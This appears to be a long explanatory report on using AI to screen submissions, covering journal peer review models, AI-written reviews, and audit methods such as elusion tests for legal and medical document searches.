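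*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Management Science*, a leading business journal, received 5,735 papers in 2025, up 22% from 4,710 in 2024. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) notes that TMLR, a machine learning journal, used to receive 500 papers about every 60 days and now receives 500 every 19 days. Delays can grow much faster than submissions. In the queueing formula used in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, the average delay is 1 divided by the gap between capacity and arrivals. If a journal can process 100 papers a month, a rise from 90 submissions to 98 makes the delay five times as long.

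Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report in *More Versus Better* that submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in the two years before. Papers with AI-written text account for nearly all of the increase. Editors can reject a paper before it reaches any referee, which is called desk rejection, usually after something closer to a skim than a careful review. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they have desk-rejected 70% of papers whose abstracts were mostly AI-written, compared with 44% of those with little or no AI text. To keep up, the journal doubled its number of senior editors, from about 30 to 60.

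The journal's figures allow a rough test of an AI-text detector as a screening filter. Of 4,715 papers submitted since ChatGPT's release, 485 received an invitation to revise. Automatically rejecting every paper whose abstract scored above 70% on the detector would have removed 10% of submissions, including 15 of those 485 papers (3%). A threshold of 30% would have removed 25% of submissions, including 11% of the 485. The true losses could be larger, because the editors may have wrongly desk-rejected some good papers with AI text. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI text no longer clearly predicted rejection, so it may be mainly a sign of who is submitting.

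Many editors seem reluctant to use such a filter. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes being asked three times in two months to review papers that Munger judged to be largely AI-written. Each time, the editors refused to act on Munger's complaint, so a referee still had to deal with the paper.

### Rejecting unread papers or letting a tool decide

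*The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) models a journal whose referees can read only a random quarter of its papers. The referees never make mistakes, and a paper is good if it would pass their review. The journal can reject the other three quarters unread or let a screening tool decide which to accept. The tool passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones.

Readers see whether the journal approved a paper but not whether a referee or the tool passed it. They value each paper at the probability that it is good. The value of the journal's approval is therefore the probability that an approved paper is good minus the probability that an unapproved paper is good.

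Let *g* be the share of good papers among all submissions. If the journal rejects what it can't read, every approved paper is good. The other papers include three quarters of the good ones, so the share of good papers among them is 0.75*g*/(1 − 0.25*g*). The value of approval is 1 minus that share, or (1 − *g*)/(1 − 0.25*g*).

If the tool decides on the unread papers, a good paper's chance of approval is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or 81.25%. A bad paper's chance is 0.75 × 0.20, or 15%. The journal approves a share *m* = 0.15 + 0.6625*g* of all papers, and the value of approval is 0.6625*g*(1 − *g*)/[*m*(1 − *m*)].

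The two values are equal when 0.1275 − 0.199*g* − 0.273*g*² = 0, which gives *g* = 0.41. The table shows what happens below, at and above that point.

| Good papers per 1,000 | Rule for unread papers | Good papers approved | Bad papers approved | Good share of approved papers | Good share of the others | Value of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Reject | 50 | 0 | 100% | 16% | 0.84 |
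| 200 | Tool decides | 163 | 120 | 58% | 5% | 0.52 |
| 410 | Reject | 103 | 0 | 100% | 34% | 0.66 |
| 410 | Tool decides | 333 | 89 | 79% | 13% | 0.66 |
| 600 | Reject | 150 | 0 | 100% | 53% | 0.47 |
| 600 | Tool decides | 488 | 60 | 89% | 25% | 0.64 |

When 600 of the 1,000 papers are good, rejecting the unread ones leaves 450 good papers without approval. More than half of the unapproved papers are then good, so readers who know this have little reason to think worse of them. Approval does less to set a paper apart, even though the journal never approves a bad one. The tool approves 60 bad papers, but it also saves enough good papers from rejection to make approval worth more. This wouldn't happen if referees had read every rejected paper, because each rejection would then be evidence that the paper was bad.

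Fourie acknowledges that the value of approval does not measure what is good for science. Approval can be valuable to the few authors who get it while many good papers go unrecognised. With 200 good papers, the tool prevents 113 false rejections but causes 120 false acceptances. Some journals might accept that trade even though their approval would lose value. With 600 good papers, the tool prevents 338 false rejections and causes 60 false acceptances.

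Most selective journals are probably below the crossing. At *Organization Science*, about 20% of the papers sent to referees were invited for revision after the reports came in. If those are the good papers, then of the two rules, rejecting unread papers would make the journal's approval more valuable for a pool with the same share of good papers. But the crossing depends heavily on the tool. By Fourie's formula, a tool that passed 90% of good papers and 5% of bad ones would move it from 41% to 20%. A tool that never passed a bad paper would be the better choice whatever the share of good papers.

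The rule also affects how much an author's reputation counts. Suppose 20% of papers from little-known universities are good, and 30% of those from famous ones. If the journal rejects papers unread, readers should give an unapproved paper a 16% chance of being good if it comes from a little-known university and 24% if it comes from a famous one. If the tool decides, those chances fall to 5% and 9%. Rejecting papers unread therefore leaves a larger gap between the two groups, even though the journal ignores authors' names. The opposite can hold when good papers are much more common. With shares of 80% and 90%, the gap would be 12 percentage points if the journal rejected papers unread and 20 if the tool decided.

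Fourie's main result assumes that the rule doesn't affect which papers are submitted. In practice, a journal that reviews carelessly gives authors a reason to send in weak papers, since some might be accepted. Jessica describes a "review death spiral" in which more submissions make reviews noisier and noisier reviews attract more submissions. If a lenient tool attracted weak papers in this way, *g* would fall and could drop below the crossing. The model also assumes that a rejected paper never gets approval elsewhere, but most authors try another journal.

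### When authors can run the tool

Fourie then lets authors use the same tool before they submit. An author can pay to fix whatever the tool would flag, such as a missing test or an inconsistent table, without changing whether the paper would satisfy an expert. This makes no difference at a journal that rejects any paper its referees haven't read, because the referees judge the underlying quality.

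Suppose an author gains $10,000 if readers are certain that their paper is good, and fixing a paper costs $3,000. Fixing helps only if the paper goes to the tool, which happens three quarters of the time, so the expected gain from fixing is three quarters of the value of approval. Authors whose papers would fail therefore have a reason to fix them only if approval is worth more than $4,000. When 20% of papers are good, approval would be worth about $5,200 if nobody fixed anything and $2,500 if everybody did, so authors keep fixing papers until the value falls to $4,000. In general, the value equals the cost of fixing divided by the share of papers that go to the tool, plus any fee for displaying the approval.

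If fixing a paper costs only $100, everybody does it and the tool passes every paper. The journal then approves 200 good papers and 600 bad ones. Its approval is worth $2,500, but would be worth $8,400 if it rejected unread papers. When every paper passes the tool, rejecting unread papers makes approval more valuable if fewer than half of the papers are good. A tool's accuracy in a trial can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy once authors have it.

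The damage may be smaller than in the model, which assumes that good and bad papers are equally hard to fix. If bad papers are usually harder to fix, a pass would still be some evidence of quality. Fixing a paper can also improve it. Before the deadline for ICML, a machine learning conference, an AI tool from Google gave authors feedback on about 4,500 papers, according to ICML (2026). The organisers offered the tool to help authors improve their work, and referees never saw the feedback.

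But some changes raise scores without improving the research. According to Bhargava and colleagues, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that a language model could get a paper a better AI review by changing only its style. Economists have a similar problem with robustness checks, in which they repeat an analysis with slightly different choices to see whether the result holds. According to dyb, Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres estimate in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap* that AI has made such analyses about 172 times cheaper, so a researcher can now try many and report only the favourable ones. To screen out false results as well as it did before, a journal that used to see 50 checks would need about 7,000. Fishman and Sekeres instead propose that researchers list every reasonable version of the analysis in advance and have software run them all.

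### An AI report for every referee

Bhargava and colleagues propose that *Management Science* and similar journals use AI without letting it reject anything, unlike the AI judge in Lin and Zhang's queueing model. Each paper would go through three steps:

1. An AI that the journal has set up for its own standards writes a critique, without recommending acceptance or rejection.
2. The authors write a reply or withdraw the paper. They can't revise it at this stage.
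3. Human referees read the paper, the critique and the reply. An editor then decides.

The critique should let referees spend less time on routine checks and more on judging whether the work is important. But if all the referees read the same critique, they may all make the same mistake.

Bhargava and colleagues express this trade-off in a formula. Each referee's rating is an average of the referee's own opinion and the AI's, with a weight *w* on the AI. *A* is the variance of the AI's error, a measure of how far its ratings tend to be from the truth, and *R* is the variance of each referee's own error. For *n* referees, the variance of the error in their average rating is

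*w*²*A* + (1 − *w*)²*R*/*n*.

A journal can reduce the second term by adding referees or giving them more time, but it cannot reduce the first, because every referee has the same AI critique. The correlation between two referees' errors is *w*²*A*/[*w*²*A* + (1 − *w*)²*R*], which rises towards 1 as they rely more on the AI.

In the paper's example, a referee's error variance *R* is 1/(1 − e^(−*t*)), where *t* is reading time. Three referees who each read for 1.2 units of time without AI have a combined error variance of 0.48. The next table applies the formulas to three referees who also see an AI critique. The AI's error variance *A* is 2, so the AI is less accurate than a single referee, whose error variance is about 1.4.

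| Weight on the AI | Correlation between two referees' errors | Error variance with the same reading time | Reading time needed to match referees without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.48 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.38 | 64% |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 67% |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.49 | 121% |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.62 | No amount is enough |

If referees give the AI a weight of 20%, the journal can maintain its accuracy with 36% less reading time. It could then handle about 56% more papers, enough for a little over two years of growth at *Management Science*'s 2025 rate. If referees give the AI a weight of 50%, even unlimited reading time can't make up for the error the referees share.

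Bhargava and colleagues use the same numbers to argue that a journal could drop from three referees to two and give each 50% more time. With a weight of 20% on the AI, the error variance would be 0.46, slightly better than the 0.48 for three referees without the AI. They attribute the improvement partly to the extra time. But two referees with that much time and no AI would have a variance of 0.60, so concentrating the work on fewer people makes the ratings less accurate, and the AI accounts for all of the improvement. Keeping three referees with the AI and the same total reading time would lower the variance to 0.38. Dropping one still makes sense if referees are hard to find.

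The comparison also makes the current system look better than it is, because many referees already use AI privately. At *Organization Science*, more than 30% of recent reviews contain some AI-written text. If several referees consult similar chatbots, their errors are already correlated, and the editor can't tell by how much. A journal that supplied the critique itself could withhold it from some referees at random and measure how much it influenced the others. NeurIPS (2026), another machine learning conference, has designed a similar experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, with open-ended help from a language model, or with more structured help.

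The formulas leave out desk rejections and withdrawals, the two places where the AI could act as a filter. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that AI critiques could help editors desk-reject weak papers faster. But an editor who skims a paper after reading a harsh critique might reject it without any referee checking whether the critique is right. Some researchers may also withdraw good papers after a wrong or discouraging critique, much as many strong job applicants abandoned their AI interviews, and the journal would probably not count these withdrawals as rejections.

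### How good AI reviews are

Shared errors matter less if they are small. If the AI's error variance were 0.7, half that of a referee, the average verdict of three referees who each gave the AI's review half the weight would have an error variance of 0.29, lower than any in the table. So the case for the proposal depends a lot on how accurate AI reviews are.

The largest deployment took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of a major AI conference, which received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 a paper, and OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing. The AI gave no scores and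 replaced no reviewers, so it did not filter any papers, but the people who chose which papers reached the second round could read its reviews.

In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among reviewers and committee members, 47% thought the AI had raised problems that a person would have struggled to find, and 49% thought it had missed things a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. Responding was voluntary, and respondents may not have noticed all of the AI's influence. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group for testing whether the reviews changed any decisions.

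Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 versions of published papers in which a language model had inserted an error. The system found 64% of the errors, while a language model given a single prompt found 43%. That is useful for reviewers, but it doesn't show how well the system would work as a filter, because every test paper contained an inserted error and the test couldn't measure how often the system would object to a sound paper. The test also didn't include human reviewers.

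King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI with unusually good human reviewers. They used 124 papers and 134 reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on colleagues' drafts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, and its reviews were better on every criterion the study measured. They contained no fabricated sources, and incorrect claims were about a third as common as in the human reviews.

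The main judge was another AI, GPT-5.5, which might prefer machine-written text. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and former journal editors who didn't know which review was which also preferred the AI's. King and Worthington report two other recent comparisons with conflicting results. Human reviews raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, while two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In a separate study, according to CMU, the older model GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, based on expert scientists' judgments.

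These results are good evidence that a referee or an author can learn a lot from an AI review, but weaker evidence for letting AI reject papers. The Harvard service told its reviewers to help authors improve their drafts and not to focus on whether a journal should publish them. A review can be full of correct and useful criticism without indicating whether the paper is in the best fifth of submissions. Applying Fourie's model requires the tool's pass rates for good and bad papers, which neither AAAI nor King and Worthington measured.

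### Unusual papers

The most common complaint in the written comments from AAAI-26 was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), the computer scientist James Zou concludes that AI is very good at spotting gaps but that judgment calls still need people. The AAAI system found 76% of the planted errors in correctness but only 45% of those that concerned a paper's significance.

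Nesseler (2026) states the worry in the title of *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*. Gartenberg and colleagues offer some support. They compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each referee's habits, and found that AI-written reviews put more emphasis on theory and less on data, and covered a narrower range of topics. But those referees used whatever chatbot they liked, however they liked, so a system a journal designed carefully might do better. Human referees also have a reputation for resisting unorthodox work, and nobody seems to have tested whether AI resists it more on the same set of papers.

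An AI with the same bias as a human referee could still do more harm if many journals used it. Suppose an unusual but good paper has a 40% chance of being accepted by the referees at any one journal. If three journals judge it independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 78%. If all three use a tool that always rejects that kind of paper, the chance is zero. A shared filter would therefore remove the advantage of Sah and Stiglitz's parallel arrangement, which is that a paper rejected by one journal can still be accepted by another. Fourie notes that Refine, an AI referee built by economists, announced partnerships with two leading economics publishers in August 2026.

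AI systems can disagree a great deal, which would preserve some of that variety. At the Agents4Science conference in 2025, three AI reviewers gave average scores of 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2 on a six-point scale, according to *Research Analysis*, a personal analysis of the data. For about half of the papers, the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart. Authors could then benefit from trying a journal with a different system, but a paper's fate may also depend on which system the journal happened to buy.

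### Missing false-rejection rates

No journal appears to have published a false-rejection rate for AI screening. One way to look for mistaken rejections is to follow rejected papers to other journals, as researchers have followed job applicants' careers. Gartenberg and colleagues tried this for *Organization Science* but could not find the vast majority of its rejected papers, many of which were probably still under review elsewhere. None of the heavily AI-written papers they did find had appeared in a selective journal. That is mildly reassuring about the editors' judgment, but it is little evidence of how well an automatic filter would do.

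A conference has come closer to using one. NeurIPS (2026) required papers in its track for argumentative essays to be substantially human-written, and checked the 969 submissions with Pangram, the detector that *Organization Science* used. It rejected 178 with no right of appeal, in some cases partly on other evidence, such as an author's denial of having used AI. Another 123 faced rejection unless their authors could prove that they had followed the rules. A rejection here is false if the paper complied with the rules, however good or bad its argument.

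Before relying on the detector, the organisers tested it on 159 conference papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it flagged less than half of the text in each. But a detector with a true error rate of about 2% could still make no errors in 159 papers, and at that rate it would make around 14 mistakes if 700 of the authors had complied. The older papers also contain none of the AI copy-editing that the rules allowed, which the organisers tested on only ten short passages. NeurIPS gives no rate of wrongful rejections. Appeals could reveal some mistakes among the 123, but not among the 178 whose authors couldn't appeal.

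Fourie suggests, as future work, running the same papers through both a screening tool and an independent expert review. A journal could do much of this cheaply by running the tool on every paper it sends to referees and hiding the results from them and the editors. If a fifth of those papers are good, about 360 papers would be enough to estimate the tool's pass rate for good papers to within ten percentage points. At AAAI's costs, the computing would cost less than $360.

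Referees make mistakes too, so this would measure the tool's agreement with them more than its accuracy. It would also leave the selective labels problem unsolved, because editors choose which papers referees see. A journal with too few referees could solve that second problem by randomly selecting some of the papers it sends them from all submissions, including those its editors would have desk-rejected.

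## Document searches: sampling the rejected pile

If a journal rejects a good paper, the author can try another journal. In document searches for medical systematic reviews and lawsuits, usually nobody else looks for what the first search missed. A systematic review combines the studies on a question. Researchers screen thousands of abstracts to find a few dozen relevant ones, and leaving some out can change the conclusion. In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents the other requests, and neither can see what the other didn't hand over.

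Searchers can greatly overestimate how many of the relevant documents they have found. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron studied lawyers searching about 40,000 documents on a train accident near San Francisco. Roitblat (2007) recounts in *Search and Information Retrieval Science* that the lawyers thought they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%. They had not anticipated all the ways people would refer to the accident, such as "disaster" or "the unfortunate incident".

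O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* that one person would need nine years to read a million documents. Lawyers can seldom read everything, so they use software that learns during the search. Reviewers read the documents it scores highest and mark each as relevant or not, and the software uses their decisions to rescore the rest. They stop when few relevant documents are turning up, and the unread documents become the rejected pile.

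### The elusion test

Roitblat, then at the company Orcatec, proposed a check on that pile in the 2007 article. He called the share of relevant documents in it "elusion". Reviewers read a random sample of the pile, and the search passes only if the sample contains no relevant documents, a rule he took from industrial quality control. If the search fails, they improve it and draw a new sample.

If a share *p* of the pile is relevant, the chance that *n* random draws contain no relevant document is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

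*n* = log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p*.

If *n* draws from the rejected pile turn up no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is therefore about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 draws with no misses. With 80 draws, the size of MIT Solve's audit, the same result would only show that the rate is below about 4%.

The number of documents to sample hardly depends on the size of the rejected pile, unless the sample is a large part of it, so the test takes little reading. Estimating recall directly would mean drawing documents from the whole collection until the sample held enough relevant ones. Roitblat calculated that a margin of error of three percentage points, at 98% confidence, could require 1,508 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, someone would have to read about 150,000 documents to find that many.

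The pass rule often fails good searches. If the true miss rate is only 0.1%, a sample of 600 still contains a relevant document 45% of the time. The rule can also be too lenient when a team tests repeatedly. If the miss rate stays at 0.5%, a search has a 5% chance of passing each test but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Roitblat mentions this problem but treats it as small.

### From a miss rate to recall

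A low miss rate can go with poor recall because the rejected pile is usually much larger than the number of relevant documents. Suppose a team finds 210 relevant documents and rejects 9,000, of which 1% are relevant. It has lost 90 of the 300 relevant documents, so its recall is only 70%. In general,

recall = found / (found + miss rate × size of the pile).

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If 600 draws from this pile contained six relevant documents, the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.2%, and recall from 52% to 86%. Showing that recall was at least 90% would take more than 1,000 draws with no relevant documents among them. Showing that it was at least 95% would take about 2,000, over a fifth of the pile.

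Lawyers often describe a sample by its margin of error. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that a margin of 2% at 95% confidence just means a random sample of about 2,400. In a pile of four million documents, a margin of two percentage points is 80,000 documents.

Recall also counts every document equally. Roitblat (2020) argues that a search can be complete when measured by topics, even if it misses some documents. That is reasonable when twenty emails record the same decision, but less so for a medical review, where missing a trial usually means losing the data on its patients.

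### Documents that people read and rejected

The elusion test samples only documents that nobody read, so it can't detect relevant documents that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives a hypothetical example with five million documents.

| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Never read |
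|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Documents sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test counts all 250,000 documents in the first column as correctly found and only the 80,000 in the last as lost, which gives a recall of 76%. Accounting for the reviewers' mistakes lowers recall to 37% (225,000 out of 605,000). These reviewers are unusually bad, since they reject more relevant documents than they accept, but a smaller error rate would also distort the estimate.

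The sample sizes come from Judge Gilbert's (2018) court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, which required an expert to assess 3,000 documents from all three groups without knowing which group each came from. Under the order, an estimated recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate search but not decisive, because the content of the missed documents also matters.

O'Halloran and colleagues compared the elusion test with a blind sample in an Irish lawsuit about a failed insurance company, where barristers searched 169,000 documents. On five topics, the elusion test overstated the recall of a leading commercial tool by 16 to 36 percentage points. On one of these, it estimated recall at 91%, while the blind sample put it at 55%. On a sixth topic, the elusion test gave 40% and the blind sample 54%, so the test doesn't always overstate recall.

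Two of the study's five authors developed the rival tool it recommends. One of them, Maura Grossman, also oversaw the search in the chicken case for the court, so the study and the order do not independently support the same method.

A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found a similar gap. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes two searches its researchers ran on 45,004 documents from an opioid maker's archive. In one, 24 reviewers worked with learning software, and the elusion test put recall at 100%. An expert who didn't know the earlier decisions then judged 1,000 random documents from the whole collection, which gave a recall estimate of 64%. The expert found only 73 relevant documents, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 53% to 75%. Reviewers had read the missing documents and rejected them, and the software had then learned from those mistakes.

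In the other search, a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the team. It also flagged more irrelevant documents. Relativity, which sells both tools, published co-author Keeling's account of the study in *Results Are In*.

After seeing the AI's reasons on 151 close calls, the expert changed ten judgments from irrelevant to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron notes that no second expert checked whether the AI had corrected the first one or merely persuaded them.

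Elusion tests remain common, partly because other checks become burdensome when relevant documents are rare, as ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* explains. In 2018 a judge ordered one even for a keyword search, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*. But courts in two large recent cases refused to accept the test as the only check. In one, about insulin prices, a judge required samples from the full collection, as eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports. The ACEDS article on the "elusion illusion" discusses the other, against Uber. Its author has advised the plaintiffs in both cases.

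The courts have said less about generative AI. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026), a law firm's briefing, found no legal authority declaring it reasonable to let these tools decide which documents are relevant.

### When to stop and where to sample

Some rules for ending a search don't require measuring recall. A team can stop after a fixed number of rounds, or after reading 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one found. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces the second rule to a common size for elusion samples.

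Other rules depend on how many relevant documents are still turning up. The Irish barristers stopped when fewer than 5% of documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200. In the searches that reached this point, recall ranged from 24% to 93%. A low yield shows that the software has run out of relevant documents it can recognise, but there may be many others it never learned to recognise. In the insulin case, the judge declined to set a stopping point in advance.

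*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) tests rules for ending a search based on an estimate of how many relevant documents remain. Ecologists use the same estimator to infer how many animals they have missed from the numbers they caught exactly once and exactly twice. If repeated searches find 30 documents once and 45 twice, the simplest form of the estimator puts the number still unfound at 30²/(2 × 45), or 10. A cautious version of the rule continues the search until it would meet its recall target even if the number remaining were at the upper end of the 95% interval. In simulations, this matched the recall of earlier methods with less reading. But the estimate will be too low if all the searches tend to overlook the same documents.

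An audit sample estimates the number of missed documents more precisely if it draws more heavily from just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. Suppose a rejected pile of 9,000 documents contains 90 relevant ones, with 60 among the 1,000 highest-scoring documents and 30 among the other 8,000. With 600 random draws from the whole pile, the estimate of 90 has a margin of error of about 72. Taking 200 draws from the first group and 400 from the second reduces the margin to about 58. Random sampling from the whole pile would require about 900 draws to achieve the same margin.

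The team then has to weight the results. Each draw from the first group stands for five documents and each draw from the second for 20. On average the sample would contain 12 relevant documents from the first group and 1.5 from the second, giving an estimate of 12 × 5 + 1.5 × 20 = 90 relevant documents lost. Without the weights, the estimate would be about 200. If the team sampled only near the threshold, it would not find out about the 30 relevant documents whose scores were most wrong.

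### Language models as abstract screeners

Medical evidence organisations allow AI screening but want review teams to test it themselves. Under a joint position by Cochrane, a leading producer of systematic reviews, and three similar bodies, review authors remain accountable for any AI they use (Flemyng, 2025). *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, explains that related guidance from 2026 says a team using AI to screen studies must validate it within its own review, but that there is no consensus on how good a tool has to be. Cochrane is testing two tools, chosen from 48 submissions, and expected results in late 2026.

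Testing a tool within a review is difficult when few studies qualify. One of the reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* had 20 eligible studies among 3,966 records, so a random sample of 600 would contain about three. Checking the rejected pile isn't much easier. If the tool had missed two studies and people read a random sample of the pile, the chance of finding neither would be the square of the unread share. To get that chance down to 5%, they would have to read 78% of the pile, so the tool would save them little work.

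Published results vary widely. The same study tested three models on five reviews and found recall of 77% to 100% at the abstract stage, with human reading reduced by 62% to 99%. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on four published reviews and found average recall of 84%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The prompts with the best F1, a score that combines recall and precision, would save a team about a third of the reading but found only 72% of the relevant studies.

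In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two versions of Meta's Llama found 67.5% and 80% of the relevant studies, and the reviewers concluded that neither should exclude studies on its own. GPT-4o did better in *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*. It passed all 13 studies that people finally included, along with 96 others, but a model with a true recall of 79% would still find all 13 about one time in 20.

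Most of these models are old by now. *Batch Size Effects on Mid-2025 State-of-the-Art Large Language Model Performance* notes that most published evaluations also tested models that are now old. Newer models may well miss fewer studies, but a review team would still have to show this for its own review question.

### When agreement hides the misses

A second model can check the rejected pile without using much human time. Witkowski, Martin and colleagues, who all work for the British company Crystallise, tested this on five reviews with 26,778 records (*Multi-AI Model Triage in Literature Reviews Concentrates Human Review*, a 2026 conference abstract). A small model rescreened everything that GPT-5 nano had rejected. In a review of chronic liver disease, this raised recall from 0.963 to 0.989, so the search would miss 11 relevant studies in every 1,000 instead of 37.

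In reviews where the small model usually repeated the first model's mistakes, it recovered only 5% to 26% of the missed studies. At those rates, 27 to 35 of the 37 would still be missed. A lack of disagreement between the models could mean that the first had missed very little or that both had missed the same studies. Witkowski and colleagues could tell which because they had human decisions to compare with, but a new review would not have those decisions.

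Deference can create the same problem when the second screener is a person. In *A TALE OF TWO THRESHOLDS*, another 2026 conference abstract, Nowak, Opalek and colleagues simulated a person screening alongside an older kind of classifier on 100 Cochrane reviews. Their system could include a record, exclude it or postpone the decision for manual review. The authors all work for Evidence Prime, whose Laser AI is one of the two tools in Cochrane's study.

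With realistic human errors, recall stayed at 95% or higher and the system postponed 2% to 3% of records. When the researchers trained the classifier on random labels, recall was still 97.5% and the system postponed 12.6% of records, enough that a team would have known something was wrong. But when the simulated person tended to agree with the classifier, recall fell below 90% while conflicts and postponements stayed low.

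When a reviewer defers to the model, most of the disputes that would reveal its errors disappear. Suppose a model wrongly rejects ten of 100 relevant studies. An independent reviewer who recognises 90% of relevant studies would dispute nine of the rejections, leaving one study lost. If the reviewer gives way in 80% of those disputes, only about two remain and about eight studies are lost. A better model that wrongly rejected only two studies would also lead to about two disputes with an independent reviewer, but almost no studies would be lost. The team can't distinguish these two cases by counting disputes, but it can with a blind audit sample.

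Checking only the studies a model favours doesn't solve this either. *WHICH ARTICLES STILL NEED HUMAN EYES?*, a conference abstract by Dhas, Govindarajaperumal and colleagues, proposes that people review the articles with the highest scores. The authors work for MadeAi, which makes the tool, and one is the company's chief marketing officer. They report 99% to 100% accuracy if people check everything that scores 7 or more out of 10, but nobody would look at the low-scoring articles. They also don't report recall, and high accuracy doesn't show that the tool finds the relevant articles, because if 1% of articles are relevant, a tool that rejects everything is 99% accurate.

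### When a second look can't settle it

A lawyer can often decide in a minute or two whether a rejected document is relevant, but a recruiter can't tell from a résumé whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. The sample-size calculations still apply in hiring, as do the reasons for hiding the filter's decisions and including cases that people rejected. But the auditor's mistakes can easily outnumber the good applicants in the sample.

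Suppose 0.5% of a rejected pile is good, and the auditor recognises 60% of good cases but wrongly approves 2% of bad ones. A sample of 600 contains three good cases on average. The auditor approves about two of them, along with 12 bad ones, and so estimates that 2.3% of the pile is good, more than four times the true share. Correcting for the auditor's error rates would help only if they were known very precisely. If the auditor approved 2.3% of bad cases instead of 2%, the same result would mean that the pile contained no good cases.

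Even in document searches, the recall estimate can depend on who reads the sample. When an independent reviewer reread the Irish elusion samples, the estimate fell from 91% to 40% for one topic and rose from 67% to 93% for another.

Checking the 14 approved cases again, more carefully, would remove most of the false alarms with little effort, but it would not recover the good case that the auditor overlooked. In some fields, outcomes become known whatever the filter decided, as with interval cancers or the hospital records in Colorado. An organisation can then track the whole rejected pile instead of a sample.

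Otherwise the employer has to send some randomly chosen rejects forward as if they had passed. The draw must be random, so choosing interviews with an exploration bonus wouldn't work. Reading 600 documents at two minutes each takes 20 hours, while 600 interviews of 40 minutes take 400 hours. An employer that had time for only 60 interviews, and found nobody suitable, would know only that the miss rate was below about 5%. In a pile of 9,000 rejected applicants, more than 400 could still be suitable.
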